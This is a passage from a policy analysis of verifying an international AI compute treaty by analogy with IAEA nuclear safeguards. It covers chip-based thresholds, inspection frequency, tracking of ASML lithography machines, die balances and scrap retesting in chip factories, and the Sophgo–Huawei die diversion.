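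| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

These times vary noticeably with the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and chips running at half their top speed, and they calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^24 in two years. They consider two years impractical for a secret project, and MIRI adds that somebody might notice a run that long.

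A limit in FLOP differs from an SQ of plutonium because a stolen chip adds to the total every day it runs, while eight kilograms of stolen plutonium stays the same amount. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, which could mean 1,000 chips for a month or 80 chips for a year. The number of missing chips that matters therefore depends on how long they could go unnoticed.

| Time between checks | Missing H100s needed for 10^24 FLOP | For 10^25 FLOP | For 10^27 FLOP |
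|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 960 | 9,600 | 960,000 |
| 90 days | 320 | 3,200 | 320,000 |
| 1 year | 79 | 790 | 79,000 |

With a limit of 10^24, the times are similar to nuclear conversion times. A thousand chips would take 29 days. That is somewhat longer than the IAEA allows for turning fresh plutonium compounds into bomb parts (one to three weeks) and about as long as its shortest estimate for spent fuel. A hundred chips would take as long as converting low-enriched uranium, and ten thousand would take three days, less than the time for plutonium metal. Like the IAEA's estimates, these figures are pessimistic, because they assume that the state already has a building with enough power, a working network and tested software, and that nothing breaks down.

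In the worst case, the chips disappear just after an inspection, so inspectors have to return before the run could finish. Governments also need time to act on what the inspectors find. Cochran raised this problem with the IAEA's goals, arguing that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state that has diverted plutonium. Conversion times are so short that the state would finish converting the plutonium before the agency's staff could prepare a report and get it through the board to the UN Security Council. If 1,000 missing chips could complete a banned run in 29 days, a visit every two weeks, twice as often as the IAEA's goal for fresh plutonium, would leave governments about two weeks to respond.

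Periodic visits are too infrequent for larger clusters. The owner of a declared cluster of 10,000 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP over a long weekend without moving any of them. Scher and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring at declared clusters, and they want each country to update its register of chips at least every 90 days. If the register were the only check, about 320 missing chips would be enough to complete a banned run between updates.

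Someone could also spread chips over many sites, each too small to declare. For example, 67 sites with 15 H100s each would hold just over 1,000 chips. Training across slow connections between sites is less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a state that is secretly breaking an agreement to try it. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the SQ with all the chips missing in a country, not just the largest group. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar test for known data centres, which would have to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a banned run. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, that means fewer than about 700,000 H100-hours in total.

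### Why the threshold falls over time

Skilled designers can build a bomb with less material, but physics sets a minimum. In Cochran's estimates, a highly capable state needs between a third and a half as much plutonium as a beginner for an explosion of the same size.

Nobody knows of a similar minimum for training AI. Researchers keep finding better model designs, data and training methods, so a given level of capability takes less computation each year. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the factor at about six.

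It is difficult to measure how much less computation later AI models need to reach a given capability, because tests quickly become too easy and models from different years have often been given different ones. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Their statistical model rates the capability of AI models and the difficulty of tests on the same scale, so that an AI model should score 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Researchers can then compare models that never took the same test and estimate the reduction in computation.

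If the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^24 in two years. If it falls threefold each year, the capability would take about 10^25. Either rate would cause trouble for a treaty with a fixed limit. Suppose 10^24 FLOP is the right limit now and the faster rate continues. In two years, 16 H100s could do equally dangerous training in 50 days, compared with five years today. With monthly checks, the number of missing chips that matters would fall from 960 to 27. In the store of 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to sample more than 10,000 chips instead of about 300.

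Scher and colleagues set their limit low to leave some margin. It is a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025. That margin would last a year at the slower rate and about seven months at the faster one, but MIRI assumed that the treaty would take one or two years to come into force. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

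Better algorithms may now matter more than bigger training runs. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall AI progress to them and the rest to more training compute and more spending on data. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both came close to the frontier with less than 10^25 FLOP, so only the strictest of the proposed bans would have stopped them. Compliance would also be hard to judge from outside, because Scher and colleagues could confidently estimate training compute from public data for only some models.

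These rates might not apply to a secret project. Companies keep many of their best methods to themselves, and a government that cannot copy or rediscover them would need more computation than the leading companies do. Inspectors could hardly rely on this difference, though, since methods leak and researchers change jobs.

Scher and colleagues also want to restrict AI research, to slow the fall in the computing power needed for dangerous AI. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and countries would ban research that makes frontier AI more efficient. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that ordinary home computers would otherwise become dangerous eventually. Such a ban seems much harder to verify than a count of chips, because checking an inventory would not reveal new ideas.

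Others want to raise the existing thresholds. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, while the EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. The two views are compatible because the thresholds have different purposes. A threshold meant to limit supervision to the largest models has to rise as models grow, while one used in a treaty to ban a particular level of capability has to fall as methods improve. An SQ for AI would be the second type.

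### Does training compute measure danger?

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers can test a model's capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. Inspectors can, however, in principle add up the computation before and during a training run. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal article, defends compute thresholds by arguing that more training compute generally improves performance, with occasional surprising leaps.

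Those leaps make it hard to find the right number. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that relate training compute to how well a model predicts text. But as MIRI explains, these laws can't be used to work out how well a model must predict text before it can design a weapon or do AI research by itself. They also assume that training methods and data quality stay the same.

#### Building on existing models

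Training now has several stages. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge amount of text. Developers then improve it with further training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the group's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

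The threshold proposed by Scher and colleagues includes this later training, but a diverter could skip pre-training by starting with somebody else's model. By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. The draft treaty therefore sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models, which 100 H100s would reach in 29 days. The IAEA similarly uses a lower SQ for uranium that is already highly enriched, because a state that starts with it has less work left to do.

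Ansari mentions distillation as another way around a threshold. Distillation means training a new model on a stronger model's answers, so that the new model benefits from computation somebody else did earlier. An inspector who counted only the final training run would underestimate the computation behind the new model.

#### Running models for longer

Computation also matters after training. A reasoning model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, and a company with enough chips can run many copies at once. A limit on training does not restrict this use, called inference. Scher and Thiergart accept that the size of a pre-training run is only sometimes a good guide to risk, and that future agreements may have to cover inference too.

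Aguirre would count the computation used for preparing data, fine-tuning and inference towards the total. The separate limit on speed, 10^20 FLOP a second, corresponds to about 100,000 H100s by Aguirre's rough conversion. Scher and colleagues hope to stop training before any model becomes dangerous to run. In August 2025 they thought existing models probably could not substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. Negotiators would have to reconsider that judgement for today's models. If it no longer holds, counting only the chips used for training would miss much of the danger.

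### Planning inspections with a disputed number

Despite these problems, a rough threshold can be useful for planning. The IAEA has planned its inspections around the nuclear values for decades, although experts dispute them. If Cochran is right that some of these values are about eight times too high, inspectors who follow the sampling formula check roughly an eighth as many items in a large store as they should. This gap is serious, but its size is known and more inspections would close it.

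The proposed AI thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, so this defence is not enough by itself. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP and monthly checks, inspectors would check about 300 chips in the store of 100,000. With a limit of 10^27, they would not need to check any, because even the whole store could not finish a banned run within a month. Governments would have to agree on the danger they want to prevent before a rough number could guide inspections.

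They would also need a quick way to change the number. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly and lower the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computation. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Aguirre would let an agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that proved safe. Because tests of AI capabilities are imprecise, Al Ramiah and colleagues also recommend a large safety margin. A general score could also hide a particular strength. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one involving images.

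If the computation needed falls sixfold a year, a threshold that is right in January will be six times too high by the next January. To keep the error below a factor of two, the panel would have to revise the threshold about every four and a half months.

Lowering the threshold eventually stops helping because inspectors cannot enforce it. One commenter on MIRI's explanation thought that 10^20 FLOP, about three days of computing on a single H100, might be enough for superintelligence, and concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing such a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the threshold falls, the search for hidden sites will fail well before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared ones. MIRI doubts that anyone could reliably monitor groups as small as 16 H100s.

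## Can chipmaking machines be tracked one by one?

The machines that print AI chips are far easier to find than a hidden group of 16 H100s. ASML built all of the few hundred extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest layers of almost all the most advanced AI chips.

### What an EUV machine does

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and is difficult to produce. Dylan Patel, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described the process in an interview in March 2026. The machine drops tiny beads of molten tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread the bead into the right shape, and the third makes it hot enough to give off EUV light. Because glass absorbs EUV light, the machine uses mirrors to direct it onto the patterned plate, called the mask, and from there onto the wafer. Air also absorbs the light, so the whole process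 happens in a vacuum.

The machine exposes one small area of the wafer, then moves the wafer and repeats this dozens of times to cover it all. According to Patel, a wafer of 3 nm-generation chips goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, of which about 20 need EUV. The rest use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. An EUV machine can print details as small as 13 nanometres, compared with about 30 for DUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

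ASML needed decades to make EUV lithography work. It shipped early machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin commercial production with EUV until 2019 (Low, Turner and Dean, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, 2026). Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML has 5,100 suppliers in total (*Annual Report 2025*). The light source comes from San Diego, the stage that holds the mask from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics from Europe. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. Nikon and Canon also worked on EUV machines but never brought one to market.

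### How many there are and where

Patel estimated that 250 to 300 EUV machines existed in early 2026. ASML recorded sales of 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, and management expected to ship about 65 in 2026, according to ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That would bring the total to between 315 and 365 by the end of the year. Patel expects about 700 by 2030. The annual sales figures count machines when ASML books the revenue, which may not be when they leave the factory, so inspectors would need a register that starts from shipping records and serial numbers.

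Only five companies use EUV machines for mass production: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron. A sixth company, the Japanese start-up Rapidus, has installed a machine in Hokkaido and plans to begin mass production in 2027, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter*. TSMC estimated in 2020 that it had about half of all active machines (Cutress, 2020, *TSMC*). China has none from ASML, because the Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019 under American pressure and export controls have kept them out since.

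### What a machine leaves behind

Moving an EUV machine takes around 40 freight containers, and ASML's engineers spend months installing it in a purpose-built clean room. The machine then needs constant maintenance, and ASML earned 8.2 billion euros from servicing and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its revenue. Inspectors could compare ASML's service records with a state's declaration, much as nuclear inspectors compare fuel serial numbers with independent data. If ASML kept sending parts to a site where the state had declared no machine, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

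Spare parts could also give inspectors a rough idea of how heavily a machine is used. ASML reuses 90 per cent of the parts returned by customers and its own factories, so inspectors could follow many parts both to and from customers. This evidence is weaker for idle machines, since a machine in a warehouse needs no parts.

Dummy machines are less of a problem than dummy fuel assemblies, because an inspector can ask the operator to expose a test wafer. A machine without its light source or mirrors would fail, so the test detects both empty shells and machines stripped for parts.

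### How much one machine could produce

Counting machines is useful because each one can expose only so many wafers a year. Dividing its exposures by the number of EUV layers gives the number of wafers it can complete. The number of working dies is then

dies per year = (exposures per year ÷ EUV layers per wafer) × dies per wafer × share that work

ASML rates its current main model at 230 wafers an hour. Patel assumes 75 an hour, with the machine running 90 per cent of the time. The difference is probably due to older machines and to layers that need more light than ASML used for its rating. The table uses these two speeds and an illustrative case between them, all with 60 H100-sized dies per wafer. Patel gives 20 EUV layers for a 3 nm wafer. The other columns use 15 because the H100 belongs to an older generation that needs fewer.

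| | Patel's speed | Middle case | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures a year | 590,000 | 1.2 million | 2.0 million |
| EUV layers per wafer | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Wafers completed | 30,000 | 80,000 | 134,000 |
| Share of dies that work | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Working dies a year | 1.2 million | 3.4 million | 8.1 million |

The ceiling assumes that the machine never stops and every die works, which no factory achieves. It is therefore a safe upper bound for planning, but the middle case is a better estimate of what a good machine might produce. All three cases assume that the factory's other equipment can keep up.

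With a training limit of 10^24 FLOP and monthly checks, the significant quantity (SQ) was 960 H100s. One machine in the middle case makes about 3,500 SQs a year. Even with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which raised the SQ to 960,000 chips, a machine running at Patel's speed makes more than one SQ a year.

D in the sampling formula is therefore 1. Inspectors would need to check 347 of 365 machines to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that one was missing, so they might as well check all of them. This is a modest job by nuclear standards, since a single Candu pond can hold far more objects.

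Inspectors would also have plenty of time to notice a stolen machine. Chips from a new production line go on sale more than a year after a lithography machine arrives, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. A secret project could move faster because it would not need to sell its chips and could prepare the building in advance. It would still need months to move and install the machine, then about three months to process the first wafers. Visits every three months would probably reveal the theft before the machine had produced any chips.

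#### Upgrades

Chipmaking capacity can grow even if the number of machines doesn't. ASML's previous main EUV model handled 160 wafers an hour, the current one handles 230, and a version due in 2027 should reach 260. The company also upgrades machines that customers already own, and in October 2026 its finance chief called this a quick way to add capacity in an existing factory. Raising 300 machines from 160 to 230 wafers an hour would add as much capacity as 131 more machines of the old type, without changing the count. A register would therefore have to list each machine's model and upgrades as well as its serial number.

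### Older machines can make AI chips too

A register of EUV machines alone would miss most of China's chipmaking. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, focus their light through a layer of very pure water. To print lines closer together than a single exposure allows, a factory can print some of them in one exposure and the rest in another, slightly shifted. This technique, called multipatterning, takes more time and ruins more dies, but Low and colleagues note that it can produce chips down to the 7 nm generation, which TSMC first made in 2018.

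China has no commercial EUV machines, but Huawei still produces chips good enough for AI. Its Ascend 910C is roughly comparable to an H100, according to a 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee cites an estimate by American officials that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. At 960 chips per SQ, that is up to about 200 SQs a year. Some of those chips may contain dies from abroad, since TSMC made nearly three million dies that a Chinese design firm secretly passed on to Huawei.

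One old machine is also enough to matter. Suppose an immersion machine averages 100 exposures an hour, each wafer needs 60 exposures, and only a fifth of the dies work. The machine would still produce about 175,000 working dies a year. If each die were equivalent to a third of an H100, a year's output would be about 60 SQs.

Immersion machines therefore belong on the register too. There are more of them, but not too many to track. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that ASML has almost 99 per cent of this market and sells about 130 machines a year. Ten years of sales at that rate would be 1,300 machines. The bigger difficulty is that most of them make chips for cars, phones and appliances, so inspectors would have to visit many factories that have nothing to do with AI.

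Even the number of DUV machines in China is unclear from public figures. Low and colleagues say that China imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024. That probably covers only immersion machines, because ASML sold 374 DUV machines of all kinds in 2024 alone, and the House committee puts China's share of ASML's DUV sales that year at 70 per cent. A treaty would have to define which models count before anyone could check whether a list was complete.

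### Servicing and second-hand parts

American export controls show how hard it is to follow a machine after delivery without the host country's help. Many of the controls depend on the customer, so a machine sold legally to one Chinese factory could end up in another that isn't allowed to buy it. American officials need advance permission from the Chinese authorities to check where it is. The House committee, quoting a letter from members of Congress, reports that Chinese security personnel escort the visitors and that a visit can take weeks or months to arrange. That is enough time to move some equipment, or at least to change what a factory is making.

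The committee also found that machines can become more capable after the sale. It cites a December 2025 Financial Times report that Chinese factories had upgraded older ASML immersion machines with second-hand parts and engineers from outside companies. The upgrades let the factories keep up production of 7 nm chips for phones and AI without buying new restricted machines. An inspector who checked only serial numbers would have missed these upgrades.

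The committee used this evidence to argue for tighter controls, but the gap it describes seems real. Congress is considering the committee's preferred remedy, the MATCH Act, which would apply controls to all of China and ban servicing controlled machines in its advanced factories. That would make verification harder, because if ASML's engineers stopped visiting those machines, nobody outside China would see them regularly, and the trade in unofficial parts and repairs would probably grow. A treaty might do better to allow official servicing on condition that the engineers' reports go to inspectors.

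Whole machines also change hands. ASML sold 27 used lithography machines and 300 new ones in 2025, and ASML (2026) reported another 17 used sales in the first half of 2026. The company does not say how many were immersion machines. ASML has a record of these sales, but it might not have one of a private sale between two chipmakers. A register would need a rule requiring both seller and buyer to report every transfer, including machines sold for scrap or parts.

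### China's own machines

ASML's records are a nearly complete list of EUV machines only as long as nobody else makes them, and China is trying to. James reported in August 2026 that China had an EUV prototype that had not yet produced any chips. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a light source with an output of 15 watts, while ASML's commercial sources produce several hundred. Li (2026) wrote in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the system is still three to five years from mass production. A few days later, Jo (2026) reached a similar view of the overall effort in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

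China is further along with DUV. Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology has delivered its first five immersion machines, which a factory is now testing for 28 nm chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). James puts the production target at five a year.

Low and colleagues use ASML's history to estimate when Chinese-made machines will be in large-scale commercial use. Their starting estimates are the mid-2030s for immersion machines good enough for 7 nm chips and the late 2030s for EUV. They suggest adjusting these for factors such as state support and the chance to learn from ASML's example. The EUV estimate rests on a single precedent. Patel expects China to have EUV machines by 2030 that work but are not ready for commercial use. The two forecasts are compatible, since ASML's EUV machines spent 13 years at that stage.

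Commercial use may be too demanding a test for a treaty, though it is the right one for competition between chipmakers. A government that wanted a few thousand chips for a secret project would not care about profit. Suppose a poor EUV machine exposed five wafers an hour, worked half the time and produced one working die in ten. With 15 EUV layers and 60 dies per wafer, it would make about 8,800 working dies a year, or nine SQs. China's prototype cannot do this yet, but it could become a problem for inspectors years before it can compete commercially with ASML's machines.

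A machine made in China would not appear in any foreign company's sales records. Inspectors would have to rely on China's declaration and look for evidence among the makers of mirrors, lasers and precision stages. Nuclear inspectors have tried the same approach with centrifuges.

### How nuclear inspectors count equipment

The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers equipment as well as material. Countries may export equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing or producing nuclear material only if the material it handles will be under safeguards. A group of supplier countries, the Zangger Committee, published a list of such items in 1974, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group published its own in 1978. Both lists are called trigger lists because exporting a listed item triggers the safeguards requirement.

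For a long time, countries did not have to tell the IAEA about each shipment of nuclear equipment. The Additional Protocol, a stronger safeguards agreement, was introduced in 1997 after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. It requires participating countries to report exports of listed equipment every three months, including the quantity and intended location. The IAEA can then ask the importing country to confirm delivery. A lithography register could copy this system. It would be simpler to run because almost all the reports would come from the Netherlands.

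Export reports record transfers, but they do not show what happens to the equipment afterwards or cover anything a country makes for itself. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers went further.

#### Iran's centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it in a thin tube called a rotor. Under the deal, Iran reduced its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and was allowed to enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them. It put the surplus into storage under IAEA monitoring and could take machines out only to replace broken ones.

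The deal also covered centrifuge parts. Iran had to declare every rotor tube, every bellows (a flexible joint used in some rotors) and the machines that formed the tubes. Inspectors could count and number the tubes and bellows, and were to monitor them with seals and cameras for 20 years. They could therefore compare the number of rotors made with the number in working centrifuges, in storage and broken. This comparison mattered because a secret enrichment plant would also have needed rotors.

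This depended on the cameras. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to the recordings. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges at declared enrichment plants until the attacks on those plants in June 2025, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges and rotors Iran had made and put elsewhere. The IAEA concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about production and stocks and could not restore it. Even with full access, inspectors would have had to rely on Iran's account of the missing period or estimate production from incomplete records.

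EUV machines should be easier to track than centrifuges. Iran could make centrifuges in ordinary workshops and hide them in ordinary buildings, while no country can yet make a commercial EUV machine without ASML and its suppliers. If cameras at a chip factory went dark for a year, inspectors could return, find the machines and check them against ASML's records, though they could not recover a count of the chips made in the meantime. The count of EUV machines would have to be more exact, however. About 5,000 of Iran's basic centrifuges would need roughly a year to make one SQ of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium, so inspectors could tolerate an error of a few centrifuges but not of a few EUV machines.

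Parts monitoring is a more useful model for machines that China makes itself. The equivalent of a centrifuge rotor would be a component that every machine needs and few factories can make, such as the large mirrors in an EUV machine or the lenses in an immersion machine. Inspectors would have to start counting before production grows, because otherwise they would have to rely on China's own account of what it had already made.

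### What the machines could make and what they did make

A complete count of chipmaking machines would show which countries lack the machines to mass-produce advanced chips, and the most chips the other countries could make. This would support other controls. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories cannot make frontier AI chips today because they would have to be too large and complex, but that tracking chipmaking equipment would help if secret production became feasible.

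For countries that have the machines, the number of machines sets too loose a limit to reveal much about AI chip production. At the speed Patel gives, 300 EUV machines could make about 370 million H100-sized dies a year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Most EUV capacity goes to phones, computers and memory, and a factory can switch a machine from a phone chip to an AI chip by changing the mask and the processing steps.

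If inspectors could trust each machine's exposure records, they could use them to narrow the range. They would then know roughly how many wafers the factory had completed, but not what was on the wafers or where they went. In the middle case, one machine completes 80,000 wafers a year, and 23 wafers carry enough working dies for one SQ.

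## Can wafers be followed through a factory?

A chip factory's software logs every step for every wafer so that engineers can trace a failure to the machine that caused it. This record is likely more detailed than inspectors will ever need, and they could use it to count AI chips months before anyone packages them. Counting becomes difficult at the electrical test, after which the factory decides which dies to keep and which to call scrap.

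### From blank wafer to packaged chip

A laser engraves a number near the edge of each blank wafer. The factory groups wafers into lots, usually of 25, and each lot travels between machines in its own box. At every stop, factory software records the time, the machine and the settings. For each exposure it also records the mask, so an inspector can tell whether a wafer carries AI chips or phone chips. Processing takes three months and involves hundreds of steps, during which a few wafers break or become defective.

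Next, a machine presses fine needles onto the contacts of each die and runs electrical tests. The result is a die map, a grid showing which positions on the wafer passed. A saw then cuts the wafer apart, and another machine uses the map to pick out the good dies.

The good dies go to a packaging plant, which joins them to high-bandwidth memory and tests the finished chips. Most leading AI chips use a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS, which connects the die and the memory through a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components allows one to four weeks for testing and cutting the wafer, then about eight weeks for packaging and final tests.

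Inspectors can count numbered wafers as well as they count fuel assemblies, and can identify them more easily. But the factory discards an uncertain share of the dies on each wafer, so inspectors need a material balance to connect the wafers with the chips.

### The die balance

A wafer printed with 60 dies has 60 dies, whether or not they work. For a factory that starts out empty, this gives

wafers started × dies per wafer = good dies + scrap + work in progress

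If the factory is already running, inspectors would use the change in work in progress over the period. Scrap includes dies on broken wafers and dies that fail the test.

Suppose a factory starts 10,000 wafers a month with 60 dies each, or 600,000 dies. Work in progress stays constant, and the factory declares 30 per cent of the dies, or 180,000, as scrap. If 1 per cent of those rejects actually work, 1,800 usable dies go uncounted every month. That is only 0.3 per cent of production, but it is almost two significant quantities (SQs), since one SQ is 960 H100s with a training limit of 10^24 FLOP and monthly checks.

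The books would still balance. Machines count the dies and the map gives each one a position, so the measurement error is close to zero, unlike in a reprocessing plant. Material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero, because the diverted dies are all listed as scrap. More accurate counting would not help, because the count is already correct and the false information is the label that marks some good dies as rejects.

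Work in progress is large but easier to check. The table applies the times above to the example.

| Stage | What inspectors can count | Time | Stock at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing and etching | Numbered wafers | About 3 months | 30,000 wafers |
| Electrical test and cutting | Positions on die maps | 1–4 weeks | 140,000–550,000 dies |
| Packaging and final test | Packages | About 8 weeks | 780,000 dies |

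A box of 25 wafers from this factory holds about 1,050 working dies, slightly more than one SQ. The 30,000 wafers in process would fill 1,200 such boxes, and inspectors would have to account for nearly all of them. The factory's machines read the wafer numbers automatically, which reduces the work, and production would not have to stop. Inspectors could compare the electronic list with the boxes and open some at random to read the numbers themselves.

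### When is a die really scrap?

Inspectors could not judge a declared scrap rate by industry norms. Epoch AI puts the share of working dies at 50 to 85 per cent for advanced processes, with lower shares for larger dies. For 600,000 dies, that range spans 210,000 dies, or about 220 SQs. A factory that scrapped 25 per cent but declared 30 per cent could hide 30,000 working dies a month, about 31 SQs, without looking unusual.

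Other products from the same factory provide a rough check. The simplest model of chipmaking assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a die. The share of good dies is then

share that work = e^(−area × defects per unit area)

An H100 die has an area of 8.14 square centimetres, so if 70 per cent of the dies work, the line produces about 0.044 defects per square centimetre. On the same line, 95.7 per cent of phone chips measuring one square centimetre should then work. If the true share for the H100 dies were 75 per cent, the figure for the phone chips would be 96.5 per cent. Inspectors would have to detect a difference of less than one percentage point using a model that ignores clusters of defects, so they could catch a crude lie about the share of working dies but probably not a careful one.

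A die can also be partly broken. The full H100 design has 144 processing blocks, and Nvidia sells its main version with 132 of them switched on, so dies with a few faulty blocks can still be sold. A die with 120 good blocks would fail that standard but could still help train a model. A state could deliberately set a high standard and collect the rejects. An agreement would need its own definition of scrap, based on how much computing a die can still do.

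#### Retesting a sample

The sampling formula for nuclear items also works well for rejected dies. If 1,800 of the 180,000 rejected dies actually work, inspectors who retest 300 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one working die. For the same chance of detecting one SQ of 960 working dies, they would need to retest about 560.

Honest factories also reject some good dies, for example because of a dirty needle. If 0.5 per cent of the rejects are normally good, finding one working die would prove nothing, and inspectors would have to estimate the rate. Telling 0.5 per cent from 1 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction, takes about 3,100 retests, which is still less than 2 per cent of the rejects.

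Someone could also rig the test so that good dies fail, and a retest on the same equipment would repeat the false result. Inspectors could guard against this by mixing in dies they know to be good. They would need these known-good dies for each design, and chip designers might object because test programs reveal a lot about how a chip works.

#### Watching the rest go into the grinder

Even after a retest, somebody could take working dies from the scrap container once the inspectors have left. To prevent this, inspectors would seal the rejects in a container straight after the test, count and sample them on their next visit, and watch the factory destroy the rest. Grinding the silicon to powder would make it "practicably irrecoverable", which is the IAEA's standard for ending safeguards. At full wafer thickness, 180,000 large dies weigh about 260 kg, so destroying a month's scrap would be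 a small job.

Engineers keep some rejects to study what went wrong. Those dies would have to stay on the books until the factory destroyed them too.

Packaging also produces scrap. Epoch AI estimates that 95 to 99 per cent of packages succeed in the mature version of CoWoS. When a package fails, its die and memory are lost too. If 97 per cent of the 420,000 packages in the example succeed, 12,600 fail. A plant could hide one SQ of finished chips by declaring a failure rate of 3.2 per cent instead of 3.0. Failed packages therefore need the same retesting and destruction as failed dies.

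### Counting memory and packaging as a check

A diverted die is of little use until someone connects it to memory. An H100 has five working memory stacks, so the 1,800 dies in the example would need 9,000. If memory makers reported every stack they shipped and packaging plants reported every one they used, inspectors could compare the two totals with the number of chips. The factory's 420,000 declared dies would use 2.1 million stacks a month. The extra 9,000 would add about 0.4 per cent, which inspectors could detect from exact records.

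AI also uses a much larger share of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging than of advanced silicon wafers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025 and 87 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about a tenth of its most advanced wafers. Epoch AI also estimates that the supply behind that year's chips was 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers and roughly 600,000 CoWoS wafers. An inspector who started with packaging would therefore have far fewer wafers to check, and most of them would be for AI chips.

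There are also few suppliers. One company does the CoWoS packaging and three make almost all the memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The memory count is the more valuable of the two checks because SK Hynix and Micron have no part in making TSMC's dies, whereas TSMC both makes and packages the dies, so a false record there could cover both stages.

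Public data is too rough for this purpose. Epoch AI says it built its dataset partly to cross-check chip sales against component use. In one such check, it looked at the 1.9 billion dollars of H20 chips, made for China, that Nvidia wrote off after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. Epoch AI used component costs to estimate that the write-off covered 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matched independent reports. But its estimates of TSMC's 3 nm wafer output in 2025 were 4 to 13 per cent above those of SemiAnalysis, depending on the quarter. The gap in the first quarter was 29,000 wafers, enough for about 1.2 million working dies at the rates used above. Outsiders can notice when hundreds of thousands of chips are missing, but inspectors would need the companies' own shipping records to notice a missing thousand.

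The memory check also has gaps. Someone could use stacks of high-bandwidth memory bought before the count began, or design an AI chip that works with ordinary memory and accept slower performance. China is trying to make its own high-bandwidth memory, which would not appear in foreign suppliers' records.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

The largest known diversion of AI dies reportedly involved an order placed through another company, not scrap. US sanctions prevented Huawei from ordering advanced chips from TSMC. According to unnamed Reuters sources cited in TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip*, Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which passed them to TSMC as its own order. Sophgo was not on the US restricted list. It denied having any business with Huawei, Clarke reported in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*.

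The scheme came to light in October 2024, after the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a TSMC die. The die matched the chip that Sophgo had ordered, and TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo.

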